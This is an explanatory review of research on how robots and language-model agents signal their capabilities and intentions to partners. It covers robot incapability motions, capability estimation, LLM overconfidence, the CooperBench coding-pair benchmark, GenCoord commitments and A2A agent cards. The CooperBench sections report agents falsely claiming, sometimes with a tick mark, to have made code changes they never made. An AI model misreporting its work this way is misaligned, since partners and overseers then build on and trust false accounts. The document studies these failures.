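A robot may also need to show that it cannot do something, because failure alone often doesn't reveal the reason. If a robot grasps a heavy cup and stops, an onlooker may not know whether the cup is too heavy, the battery is flat or the robot is waiting for permission. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) presents a way for a robot to show both what it is trying to do and why it can't.

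Their method applies when the robot's hand can't move any further. The robot keeps its hand there and looks for a smooth movement of the rest of its body that resembles the part of the task it can't complete. If a cup is too heavy to lift, the robot keeps hold of it and raises its elbow, as though straining to lift it. If a shelf won't budge, the robot leaves its hand on the shelf and pushes its body forward.

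The difficulty was in defining "resembles". Kwon and colleagues first tried matching how the joints would have moved in a successful attempt, but this made the elbow go down when the robot was trying to lift. Matching where the elbow and shoulder would have gone made the robot swing sideways when it was trying to push. It worked better to have the elbow, shoulder and base copy the movement that the hand could not make. The method scores each of these body parts by

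(distance the part moves) × (distance the hand should have moved) × (cos θ)^k

where θ is the angle between the two movements, and then adds up the scores. A larger k puts more weight on direction. Suppose the hand should have gone straight up. If k is 1, an elbow movement of 14 cm at 40 degrees from vertical beats one of 10 cm straight up, because 14 × 0.77 is about 10.7. If k is 3, the value used for the final motions, the crooked movement counts for only 6.3 and the straight one wins.

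In preliminary studies, people preferred the robot to make the attempt quickly, return at a moderate speed and do this three times. Kwon and colleagues then showed 120 people videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. Half saw the new motions, while the others saw the robot repeat the failing action, backing away and returning to the same point three times.

| | Repeated failure | New motion |
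|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct goal from four | 60% | 95% |
| Average rank of the correct cause, out of five | 3.02 | 1.98 |

The new motion made the goal clearer mainly in the pushing tasks. A robot reaching for a cup is probably trying to lift it, but a robot resting its hand on a shelf could be doing so for many reasons. The average rank of about 2 for the cause is better than it seems, because one of the other four options was that the robot wasn't strong enough, which is hard to tell apart from the cup being too heavy. People who compared the two motions also said they would be more willing to help the robot and work with it again if it used the new one.

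People judged videos of the robot, so the results don't show whether a team would work better. Kwon and colleagues hoped that understanding one failure would help people predict others, but they did not test, for example, whether viewers could tell which other objects the robot could lift. The method also can't show that a robot has failed to grasp or see something. It takes between half a second and a few seconds, which is quick enough to use during a task, but the robot first has to detect that it is stuck.

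### Working out capability from behaviour

If B gives no signal, A can try to infer what B can do from how they worked together before. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for this called CE-CM. It describes a partner as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each capability the partner has. An action that needs a missing capability has no effect.

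After each task, the method samples many possible lists of the partner's capabilities and uses a planner to simulate how the pair would have done the task if each list were correct. It keeps the lists whose simulated behaviour is close enough to what the pair did. The share of kept lists that include a capability is the estimated probability that the partner has it. The agent then plans the next task on the assumption that the partner has every capability with a probability above 50 per cent.

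Suppose the list covers only lifting panels and using a screwdriver, and A starts by assuming an 80 per cent chance that B has each capability, the figure used in the household tests below. Out of 500 samples, about 320 have both capabilities, 80 have only lifting, 80 have only the screwdriver and 20 have neither. A then carries all the panels while B drives the screws. If the planner's best plan would have had B carry the panels when B could lift, only the 80 screwdriver-only samples match what happened, so A concludes that B can't lift.

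But if it makes no difference who carries the panels, the planner might give them to A even when B can lift them. The 320 samples with both capabilities then match too. Lifting is in 320 of the 400 kept samples, or 80 per cent, so A has learned nothing about whether B can lift.

The simulated tests show the same contrast. In a household task with 20 capabilities, action costs usually made one division of work best. After five tasks, CE-CM's estimates had almost no errors. At first, the simulated human had to correct about 75 per cent of the robot's actions. That share fell below 30 per cent for a partner with few limitations and below 5 per cent for one with many.

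In a version of Overcooked with ten capabilities, many plans were about equally good. CE-CM still misjudged only about two in ten capabilities after five tasks, and it assigned far fewer impossible actions. But in two of the three conditions, the partner had to correct it almost as often as before. Knowing what the partner could do wasn't enough to predict which of these plans it would follow.

The problem was harder with human players. Fifteen people each played 15 recorded games with a software assistant, which they could overrule. The researchers disabled certain actions to give each player known limitations. The players' behaviour rarely matched the planner's single prediction, so CE-CM rejected nearly every list, including correct ones. An extended version, CE-CM-Div, simulates up to 50 different strategies for each list and keeps the list if any strategy is close to what the person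 did.

| What the player could not do | Error, one strategy | Error, diverse strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Handle vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Cut or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The error is the share of the ten capabilities that the method got wrong. Allowing for diverse strategies clearly reduced it, but the original method was a weak baseline, since tossing a coin for each capability would give an error of about 0.5. In the paper's list of capabilities, players in the first and third groups lacked three of the ten, so assuming that they could do everything would have given an error of 0.30, about the same as the improved method. The researchers worked from recordings, so they did not test whether these estimates would have helped anyone play better.

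### Unable or unwilling

Tisnikar and colleagues give the example of a person who leaves a bulky object for a household robot to carry. The person may be unable to carry it, or may have decided that the robot should. Considering more strategies keeps the method from ruling out the second explanation too soon, but more lists of capabilities then fit the same behaviour. Tisnikar and colleagues suggest estimating the person's preferences and capabilities together.

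One successful lift proves that B can lift, but not lifting is weaker evidence that B can't, because B could have other reasons. Suppose A starts out 80 per cent sure that B is able, and thinks an able B would leave a panel to A half the time. After B leaves one panel, A's estimate falls to 67 per cent, and after two it falls to 50. That is below the 57 per cent A needs to attempt the frame, so A takes the safe option. B then gets no chance to show that it can lift the frame, and A may never discover its mistake.

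A signal could prevent this, and at even odds it would be worth 3. B could lift a panel for a moment, put it back and return to the screws, which would show some ability without changing who does what. Or it could say "I can lift, but I'm leaving the panels to you", which would state its capability and its intention separately. The straining robot of Kwon and colleagues� shows what it can't do. A robot that visibly tries and fails is probably not just leaving the work to someone else, unless it has a reason to fake the attempt.

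### Do language models know what they can do?

An agent's honest statement about its abilities helps only if it is accurate. Researchers have tested this in language models by asking them to estimate their probability of succeeding at a task, then comparing the estimates with the results. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 programming tasks. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) used tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) used open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The table gives the average predictions the models made before starting work.

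| Model | Task | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal | 86% | 73% |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal | 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal | 80% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Programming | 70% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Programming | 64% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Programming | 99% | 22% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Conjectures | 62% | 10% |

Every model overestimated itself. In one terminal task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both gave themselves an 88 per cent chance of success, so a partner who had only those estimates couldn't have told which was more likely to succeed. GLM then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

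In the last row, ChatGPT chose the conjectures itself and kept only those it thought it had at least an even chance of resolving. This favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. Similarly, a partner who picks whichever agent sounds most confident can end up with one that has overestimated itself, even if all the agents are honest. The attempts also had no fixed time limit, so 10 per cent is the result of one campaign and not a stable measure of what the model can do.

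Even so, the model's estimates were somewhat informative. If one solved and one unsolved conjecture were picked at random, there was a 71 per cent chance that the model had given the solved one the higher estimate, compared with 50 per cent by chance. It resolved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75 per cent or more, and five of the other 70. Its estimates were therefore of some use for deciding which problem to try first, but misleading about whether to try at all. If the true success rate were 10 per cent, a partner who believed the average forecast and chose the joint lift would lose about 2.6 per attempt on average.

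In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, the same measure was 62 per cent for GPT, 64 for Claude and 53 for Gemini before work began. It was slightly lower, though not significantly, when another copy of the model reviewed the finished work. One possible reason is that plausible-looking work reassures the reviewer. For one task, the reviewer's estimate rose from 45 to 82 per cent after it saw the proposed fix, which then failed.

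Asking the reviewer to look for bugs first reduced overconfidence in all three models. With the ordinary prompt, reviewers gave 72 per cent of failed work at least a 70 per cent chance of being right, compared with 45 per cent with the bug-hunting prompt. If unable agents in the lift example claimed to be able at these rates, and able agents always did, a claim would be worth 0.1 at the first rate and 1.2 at the second. For GPT, though, the bug-hunting prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad work almost equally, so a partner who knew how much GPT usually overestimates could have made that correction without the prompt.

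The wording of the question also matters. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares asking models about their ability with asking them how much effort a task would take. It reports that, on the harder of two sets of tasks, the estimates based on effort were closer to the truth for 11 of 12 models and equally close for the other.

Penalties for failure aren't enough to make a model judge its capabilities accurately. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. Each model could do about half of the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. The models' choices mostly made sense given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many contracts after repeated failures, and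 its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half, and its profit rose. It became more cautious overall without getting better at telling which contracts it could fulfil.

Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning in this experiment, and newer models may learn better from failure. But more capable models haven't reliably had better self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues found that self-knowledge improved with general ability in Claude models but not in GPT or Llama models. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) also found that larger models weren't consistently better at predicting which questions they would find hard.

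### Records of past work

A partner could rely on measured results instead of an agent's own description. In *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, Gu (2026) proposes building capability profiles for language models from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Gu sorts the prompts into 30 types by meaning, and a model's profile is its win rate on each type.

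When a new request arrives, the system shows the user its guess at the task type, which the user can correct. It then picks the model with the highest win rate for that type. Gu treats frequent ties among voters on similar prompts as a sign of uncertainty, and in those cases the system adds a safeguard, such as a clarifying question or a second model to check the work. The system also shows the user the reasons for the choice.

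So far, there is little evidence that the task types help. When Gu used them to help predict the outcome of a comparison, accuracy rose only from 54.1 to 54.8 per cent. This prediction also used information about the two answers, which a system wouldn't have when deciding whom to ask. Gu did not test whether people delegate better with the profiles. A win rate is also an imperfect measure of capability, because it rises if a model happens to face weak opponents, and a model can win a vote with a wrong answer.

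Finer categories might not fix this. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' performance varied widely between prediction tasks based on the same dataset, so success on one task was a poor guide to success on another. It also found that models were comparatively unreliable at rating their own skill from a task description.

Narrow categories also contain fewer results. If B has succeeded in 6 of 10 similar lifts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 31 to 83 per cent, so A can't tell whether it is above the 57 per cent that makes lifting worthwhile. Even 60 successes in 100 leave a range of about 50 to 69 per cent, which still includes 57. *CADMAS-CTX* (2026) describes a system that tracks each agent's results separately by context, because relying on a single skill score can send work to the wrong agent. The system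 is more cautious where it has few results.

An agent's track record is hard to exaggerate, and it doesn't depend on the agent knowing its own abilities. But somebody has to collect the record, and it can go out of date when a developer updates the model. Prakash suggests labelling each quality score by its origin, so that a partner can give less weight to an agent's own claim, including one on a published agent card, than to a measurement or an outside test. The value of these labels depends on how reliable the tester is.

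Self-description is still useful because an agent can give it at a first meeting and can refer to the exact task. In *MetaCogAgent* (2026), each agent states its confidence, the system adjusts this using a profile of the agent's past results, and the agent offers the task to others if the combined score is too low. An agent with no record may need a small trial to start one, such as lifting one panel before the whole frame.

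## Language-model agents sharing a real task

An agent that describes its abilities accurately still has to make its work fit its partner's. In the laboratory games, a message only had to name one of two actions, but on a real task, an agent can truthfully announce which part it will do and still leave out a detail its partner needs, or finish something different from what it announced. Programming is convenient for studying this because language models already do a lot of it, and automatic tests show whether the combined work runs.

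### Two programmers, two copies

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source programs. Each task has two features to add, one per agent. Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the program, but it can message its partner in plain English at any time. Afterward, the evaluation software merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass.

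The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines. Before testing any agents, the researchers wrote a joint solution for each group of features, which showed that the features can always coexist. But in 77 per cent of tasks, the researchers' separate solutions for the two features conflicted, so agents that ignored each other would often write conflicting code.

For comparison, a single agent built both features.

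| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% |

In their summary, Khatua and colleagues report that the two leading models succeeded about 25 per cent of the time in pairs, roughly half as often as alone. The full counts in the table show the pairs doing slightly better. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. On 46 tasks that were evidently easier than average, adding agents lowered the success rate from 69 per cent with two to 47 with three and 30 with four.

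Two results in the October 2026 conference version of the paper are evidence against the idea that splitting the work simply makes these tasks harder for anyone. Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of human developers solved about nine in ten tasks under the same constraints. On tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models still failed about half the time when working in pairs.

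### What the messages achieved

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, divided about evenly between plans, questions and status updates. Yet when Khatua and colleagues switched off messaging, GPT-5 pairs still succeeded 28 per cent of the time, and the success rate of Claude pairs rose slightly, from 26 to 27 per cent.

The messages did reduce merge conflicts, which occur when two sets of changes alter the same stretch of code and the merging program can't combine them automatically. With an ordinary merge and no repairs, messages raised the success rates of the two leading models, GPT-5 from 14 to 20 per cent and Claude from 12 to 17. But the evaluation software then tried to repair failed merges, first by keeping both agents' lines and then by using a small model trained to fix trivial conflicts. These repairs helped the pairs without messages more, which eliminated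 the advantage of messaging. The finding that messages don't help therefore depends partly on the repairs, at least for these two models.

Conflicts occurred in 29 per cent of runs in which an agent announced a plan in its first message, compared with 52 per cent of other runs. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned line numbers more often (33 times per run instead of 23) and sent more plans for each question they asked. Khatua and colleagues see frequent questions as a symptom of trouble. These are correlations, and agents may be more likely to announce a plan early when a task is easy to divide. But early plans went with significantly fewer conflicts at seven of eight levels of difficulty, so easy tasks probably don't explain the whole difference.

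Agents can agree on where to edit without agreeing on what to write. In one task, two agents had to extend a function in Jinja, a tool for filling in text templates. The function groups items by some property, such as users by city. The first agent was adding an option, meant to be off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different. The second was adding an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about line numbers and who would edit what. The first agent mentioned the intended default, but the second, which had added both options to its own copy to prevent a conflict, reported that the first agent's option was on. The task failed because neither noticed the discrepancy, which a single sentence confirming the default would have resolved.

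The agents' instructions may have contributed to this. The prompt included instructions to prevent merge conflicts, name exact files and line numbers, and send a final status update, but none to confirm names, default values or how the two features should behave together. Khatua and colleagues report that improving the prompt brought only marginal gains, but their revisions were mostly about avoiding overlapping edits. Repeating the test with an added instruction to agree on behaviour would be useful.

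Many messages were also ineffective in more basic ways. The researchers used a language model to find bad exchanges, requiring exact quotations as evidence, and grouped them into three types:

- **Repetition.** An agent restates what it has done in slightly different words. This uses up steps without telling its partner anything new.
- **Unresponsiveness.** An agent ignores a direct question or gives a vague answer, so its partner has to guess.
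- **False claims.** An agent says that it has made a change when it hasn't, or describes the code wrongly. This does most damage when nobody corrects it and the partner builds on it.

A message can also be clear and true but arrive after the partner has already made the decision it was meant to inform.

### Why the pairs failed

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the underlying causes. They attributed 42 per cent to wrong expectations about the partner, 32 per cent to broken commitments and 26 per cent to poor communication. With only 50 runs, each share could be off by 12 to 14 percentage points, so the order of the three is uncertain.

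An agent has wrong expectations when it has heard its partner's plan but works as though the partner isn't carrying it out. In one run, an agent announced where it would insert a shared list of text filters. Its partner said it would use that list, then wrote its code as if the list would not exist. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a more blatant case of duplicated work, in which one agent warned its partner that copying a certain section would make the merge fail. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the other agent's part. Its copy contained a mistake and ended up in the merged program.

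In a typical broken commitment, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 that would run before anything else in a function. It later reported, with a tick mark, that it had added the check, but the check was missing after the merge. Its partner had relied on the promise and couldn't see the agent's copy of the code to verify it. When an agent breaks a promise like this, its partner can't tell whether it forgot, which is a lapse in carrying out an intention, or tried and failed to write the code, which is a lack of capability.

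In the example of poor communication, one agent asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer, so both carried on with assumptions that might conflict.

Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the wrong expectations. Models learn to be wary of claims they can't check, which makes sense when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent working on a separate copy of the code can't check any of its partner's claims about their work. Agents could paste the exact line of code they have written into their messages, so that their partners have something definite to build on.

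In the rare successes, the agents sent more definite messages. Some pairs divided the roles and both agents explicitly confirmed the split. Others assigned each agent its own range of lines. In the successful negotiations, one agent proposed several complete plans that spelled out what both agents would do, and its partner only had to pick one. This resembles the one-way announcements that worked so well in the battle of the sexes, except that the listener has some say in the result.

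### Where the gap stands

In *Relic* (2026), Du, Zhang and colleagues compare their system with published CooperBench runs by GPT-5.5, a newer model than those in the original test. They also audited the benchmark and concluded that 183 of the 652 tasks were unsound, because the tests required something that the instructions didn't state or left open. One test required the exact words "Editing failed", and another used the name "compression" for an option that the instructions called "compress".

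| GPT-5.5 | All 652 tasks | The 469 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| Two equal partners | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| Team with a leader | 61.8% | 74.4% |

The penalty for working as equal partners has shrunk from about 20 points with GPT-5 to 5 with GPT-5.5. Part of the improvement may come from better tools, because the GPT-5.5 partners could share code through git, the standard version-control program, while the GPT-5 pairs could only exchange messages. Not every newer model has improved this way. On 47 sound tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 26 times alone but only 13 times as a pair of equals.

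The audit lowers confidence in the absolute scores but doesn't change how the three arrangements rank. It also raises a question about the human comparison, because people would have struggled to solve nine in ten tasks if more than a quarter had unstated requirements, unless they worked on a selection with fewer flawed tasks.

Most tests of late-2026 models use other arrangements. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 working alone and in teams where a lead agent assigned parts of the job. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as a single agent, and their scores differed significantly from a single agent's in only one of four comparisons. A leader seems to prevent much of the harm that equal partners do to each other, but the extra agents often add little.

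Agents that work for different people still do worse than one agent that serves everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found this in all four of its simulated environments, which included a shared budget and a group food order, with frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The agents' users could want different things, so some of the loss may come from conflicts of interest that CooperBench leaves out. Teams of agents with unequal abilities also struggle. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 3 to 20 such agents cooperate in a simulated game world, and the best model completed 52 per cent of the tasks. The agents confused their roles and lost track of shared plans, though the models tested were fairly small or old.

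Communication can also help a great deal. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents shared findings through a common folder while working on the same hard puzzles. A communicating team solved as many puzzles as a group four times its size whose agents worked independently. Communication helped only when the agents had enough computing time and a clear measure of progress. The task is also more forgiving than shared programming, because an agent can use or ignore a teammate's discovery without breaking anyone else's work.

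### A message that divides the work

A designer can require agents to write specific messages. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives two agents a compact language in which every proposal states what the sender will do and what it wants its partner to do next. The paper tests this language in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things from them.

In the main example, agent A knows that someone has ordered a crafting table, and agent B knows which of them is assigned to make it. Both can make one, so the assignment is a matter of responsibility, such as who has authorisation. A should hand over wooden planks if the job is B's, or make the table and hand that over if the job is A's. Neither agent knows enough to choose the right division of work alone.

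A begins with a proposal. In ordinary words, its message is:

Own work: get the planks, then deliver them to B.
Request to B: make a crafting table, then put it in the order chest.

The second line is the requested continuation. If B is responsible for making the table, it accepts. If A is responsible, B sends a counteroffer in which A makes the table before handing it over. A then revises its proposal to match, and B only has to put the finished table in the chest. B can also reject the proposal, in which case neither agent has any obligation.

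Before anyone starts work, a fixed program checks that the two parts fit. The item, the quantity, the giver and the receiver must match, and no step may wait for a later one. Only then does the program record a commitment, which specifies what each agent owes the other and when it falls due. Zhu and colleagues write a conditional commitment in the form

C(who owes it, to whom, condition, result)

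If B is to make the table, the pair have two:

C(A, B, none, B has the planks)

C(B, A, B has the planks, the table is in the order chest)

A owes the planks immediately. B owes the table only once it has the planks, so B hasn't broken its promise if A never delivers them. The software checks the agents' inventories to verify the handoff and keeps a record of it, which still counts after B has turned the planks into a table. A CooperBench agent had no such check and had to trust its partner's tick mark.

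Joint intentions, the theory behind Tambe's helicopter pilots, requires teammates to report when a shared goal is finished or impossible. GenCoord's narrower commitments specify what each agent is responsible for at a handoff, but the researchers tested them only in environments that did not change unexpectedly.

### Faster agreement on easy tasks

Zhu and colleagues trained a very small language model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to use three message formats. It completed all 128 test tasks with each format.

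| Format | Median time to reach a commitment | Data sent between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Compact language | 2.27 seconds | 76 bytes |
| Same content with full labels (JSON) | 7.07 seconds | 303 bytes |
| Free-form talk | 7.13 seconds | 1,061 bytes |

The compact language cut the median commitment time by 68.2 per cent compared with free-form talk. Structure alone saved little time. JSON (middle row) carried the same information in the same structure as the compact language, but took almost as long as free-form talk because the model had to generate about as much text. Whole episodes became only 17 per cent shorter with the compact language, because the agents spent most of their time moving around and making things.

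With a much larger model from DeepSeek, the compact language succeeded in all 768 trials and free-form talk in 766. The average commitment time fell by 30 per cent. These tasks were too easy to show whether the format prevents failures like those in CooperBench, because free-form talk hardly ever failed.

A commitment can also cover more than the next step. In a separate test on four kinds of task that the small model had not trained on, agents either committed to the whole sequence or stopped to decide again after collecting the materials. Committing to the whole sequence raised success from 91.3 to 98.1 per cent and cut the number of decisions by about a third. All of the gain in success came from the two kinds of task that varied the receiver's share of the work or what happened after the handoff, since both versions succeeded every time on the other two. A long commitment would be riskier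 where conditions change, because the agents might have to renegotiate halfway through.

When DeepSeek wrote the first proposal and then revised it in response to B's reply, it completed 86 per cent of 480 trials. The researchers also replaced B's reply with the wrong one. The agents still formed 403 commitments, fulfilled every one and delivered a finished table, but the wrong agent had made it each time, so they completed none of the 480 tasks as assigned. Checking only whether agents keep their commitments would miss this error.

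The main obstacle for agents that are strangers to each other is that both must know the same skills (such as obtaining, delivering and crafting items) and use the same names for them, with the same meanings. Zhu and colleagues relaxed part of this requirement by withholding the task's structure from the receiver. When a program wrote out the necessary steps correctly, receivers completed 456 test cases using only the shared list of basic skills. When the small model had to write out the steps without further training, it produced complete instructions only 43 per cent of the time. An agent that had never seen the skill list would also need a way to learn what "craft" requires before it could agree to do it, and the other agent would need to know whether it could do it.

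### Honest estimates that carry no information

A shared vocabulary doesn't ensure that agents exchange the right facts. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of two agents checking an order. One knows which type of connector the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. The two possible types are equally likely, and neither agent knows which one the other has seen. Asked how likely it is that the connectors match, each correctly answers 50 per cent. They would give the same answer whichever type they had seen, so they learn nothing by exchanging estimates. If they exchange the types instead, they know for certain whether the connectors match.

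The same thing can happen with capabilities. Suppose A has either a flat or a cross-head screwdriver, and B has screws of one kind or the other. Both can honestly estimate a 50 per cent chance that they can assemble the cabinet, but sharing that estimate won't help until they tell each other which kind they have.

Chu and Shen measure this problem as

reporting loss = uncertainty left after hearing the estimates − uncertainty left after hearing the observations

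Both terms are defined for a listener who reasons perfectly and has exact estimates, so any loss comes from the form of the message. For the connectors, the observations remove all uncertainty but the estimates leave one yes-or-no question completely open, so the reporting loss is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Sometimes estimates are all a team needs. Suppose three agents each read a different sensor on a machine that is equally likely to be faulty or sound. Each sensor is right 70 per cent of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the others'. If all three indicate a fault, each agent reports a 70 per cent chance, which is odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the odds gives the correct joint answer:

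(7/3)³ ≈ 12.7, or a probability of about 93 per cent

If the agents had also seen the same inspection report, each estimate would include it, and the listener would have to divide out the extra copies. The method works because each reading is evidence about the fault by itself, whereas a connector type is evidence about a match only in combination with the other connector type.

Chu and Shen compared two sizes of Qwen3.5 and a small Gemma 4 model with the exact Bayesian answer on tasks of both kinds. On the sensor task, combining the Qwen models' estimates gave the exact answer for all 32 possible patterns of readings. On a harder version of the connector task, which added capacity and temperature requirements, combined estimates were right in only 44 of 60 cases for all three models. When a relay passed on the underlying specifications instead, the models got all 60 right.

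A third set of tasks mixed the two kinds of evidence in different proportions. For the larger Qwen model, the measured penalty for sending estimates was always within 0.020 of the theoretical reporting loss. The smaller model's penalty differed more from the theoretical loss because the model also made mistakes in estimating probabilities and in using the full evidence.

Agents can also choose the wrong facts to send or fail to use the right ones. In a lookup task, one agent had an error code and the other had a manual with 16 or 64 entries, each a yes or no on whether the machine needed servicing. When messages could total only 64 tokens (roughly, word fragments), the agent with the manual couldn't always fit in the relevant entry if it didn't know the code. Sending as much of the manual as would fit gave 74 right answers out of 100. When the agent with the code sent it before the other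 replied, the Qwen models got all 100 right.

Asking first isn't always necessary, though. With a more compact code, the whole manual fitted into one message, and sending it all worked just as well as asking in all 50 cases tested. Agents also sometimes fail to ask when they should. Gemma left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and letting it ask gave no better results than sending the manual blindly.

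Even a complete message can fail. When the manual had 1,024 entries, the compact version still fitted within a 256-token limit, but the larger Qwen model found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. With eight times as much room to reason, it got all 25. A message that saves the sender words can therefore require a lot of reasoning from the receiver.

### What agents say, when they say it and what they do

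The three studies find failures at different points, partly because their designs rule out different kinds of failure. Chu and Shen's relay copies facts exactly, so agents can't misreport them, and no agent has to keep a promise. GenCoord's software checks every promised step. In one set of its tests, a model chose the division of work from a written description, and 2,198 trials failed after the agents had reached a commitment. In 2,181 of those, the agents did what they had committed to, but it was the wrong work. In the other 17, something went wrong while they were doing it. CooperBench has none of these safeguards, and about three-quarters of the failures in its hand-read sample came from agents that disregarded what they had heard or didn't do what they had promised.

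A message's content matters most when an agent can't learn a fact any other way. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested whether programming agents could adapt to a change that affected shared code. Without a message about the change, every model scored 0. With the message, frontier models scored a perfect 1 and a small model scored 0.6. The small model had the information but made stray edits or left the work unfinished, so a better message wouldn't have helped it.

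A good message can be useless if it arrives too late. When many agents edited at once in the same benchmark, a system warned them about clashes only after they had made the edit. GenCoord avoids this by letting no agent start until the parts fit. Paliskara and colleagues used a simpler rule that blocked agents from placing a group food order until they had read their messages. This rescued more failed orders than running them again.

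Better agreements don't ensure that agents carry them out. Du and colleagues gave new team members working rules that earlier teams had developed, such as having a colleague review any change to shared code. The newcomers' programs passed 25 per cent of the tests without the rules, 35 per cent with the rules as text, and 41 per cent when software also enforced them. The gain from enforcement is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 1 to 16 points, but it is consistent with the broken promises in CooperBench, where nothing enforced an agreement.

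Some of the strongest recent models still struggle to carry out the work. In *SWE-CoWork*, Xuan (2026) placed single agents in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, who between them knew the software's requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93 per cent of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64 per cent of the requirements that its colleagues knew, partly because agents didn't follow up when someone put off answering. Of the requirements that agents reported as complete, 31 per cent failed their tests. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that GPT-6 Astra fully completed 8 of the 101 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start, its test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, but it completed no more assignments.

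## Signals of capability and intent in deployed systems

Deployed systems already signal both capability and intent. Software agents publish lists of their skills, which are claims about capability. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners exchange the direction each aircraft should take, and some automated cars have lights that show people nearby what the car is doing or about to do.

### A skill list for software agents

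The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets software agents from different makers find each other and hand over work. Google released it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Version 1.0 dates from March 2026, and more than 150 organisations support the protocol, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026).

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires any agent that accepts work through A2A to provide an agent card, a file that describes the agent in a standard format. The card has eight required fields. Here is what they might contain for an invented agent that plans furniture assembly.

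| Field | Contents | How a client could check it |
|---|---|---|
| name, description, version | Cabinet Planner; plans the assembly of flat-packed furniture; 1.2.0 | It can check only that the fields are there |
| supportedInterfaces | The agent's address and the message formats it accepts there | Contact the agent |
| capabilities | Can send progress updates | Ask for updates |
| defaultInputModes, defaultOutputModes | Accepts text and photos; returns text | Send a photo and see what comes back |
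| skills | Two-person plan: divides the building of a cabinet between two workers | Give it a job and judge the result |

Confusingly, the "capabilities" field covers only technical features of the connection, while the "skills" field lists what the agent can do. Each skill needs an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords, and can include sample requests. The specification describes skills as things the agent is "likely to succeed at", but it has no standard field for how likely, so an agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time could publish the same card as one that succeeds 55 per cent of the time.

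Suppose agent A needs an assembly plan. A can look for the planner's card at a fixed place on the planner's website, in a catalogue, or at an address that A's owner has entered. A typically uses a language model to check whether the skill on the card fits the job. A then sends its request to the first listed interface it can use, and the planner either replies at once or opens a task whose status A can follow.

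A2A doesn't define what any skill means. As Ghumare notes, a language model or the client's own list determines which agent fits a job. In GenCoord, two agents could form precise commitments because they used the same names for the same skills. A2A is easier for an unfamiliar agent to join, but the client has to interpret whatever that agent has written.

A2A conveys much less about intention. A can see that a task is in progress, completed or failed, but the protocol deliberately lets agents keep their plans and tools private. An agent can also mark a task "rejected", whether it can't do the job or won't. Unless the agent explains, A can't tell which, just as A couldn't tell when B left the cabinet panels for A to carry.

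A2A provides few ways to handle disputes. The client chooses which agent to ask, and that agent can accept, ask for more information or refuse. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the protocol also doesn't cover the legal relationship between the two organisations, so a client misled by an agent's card would have to rely on a contract or the general law.

### Few public cards, and few tests of their truth

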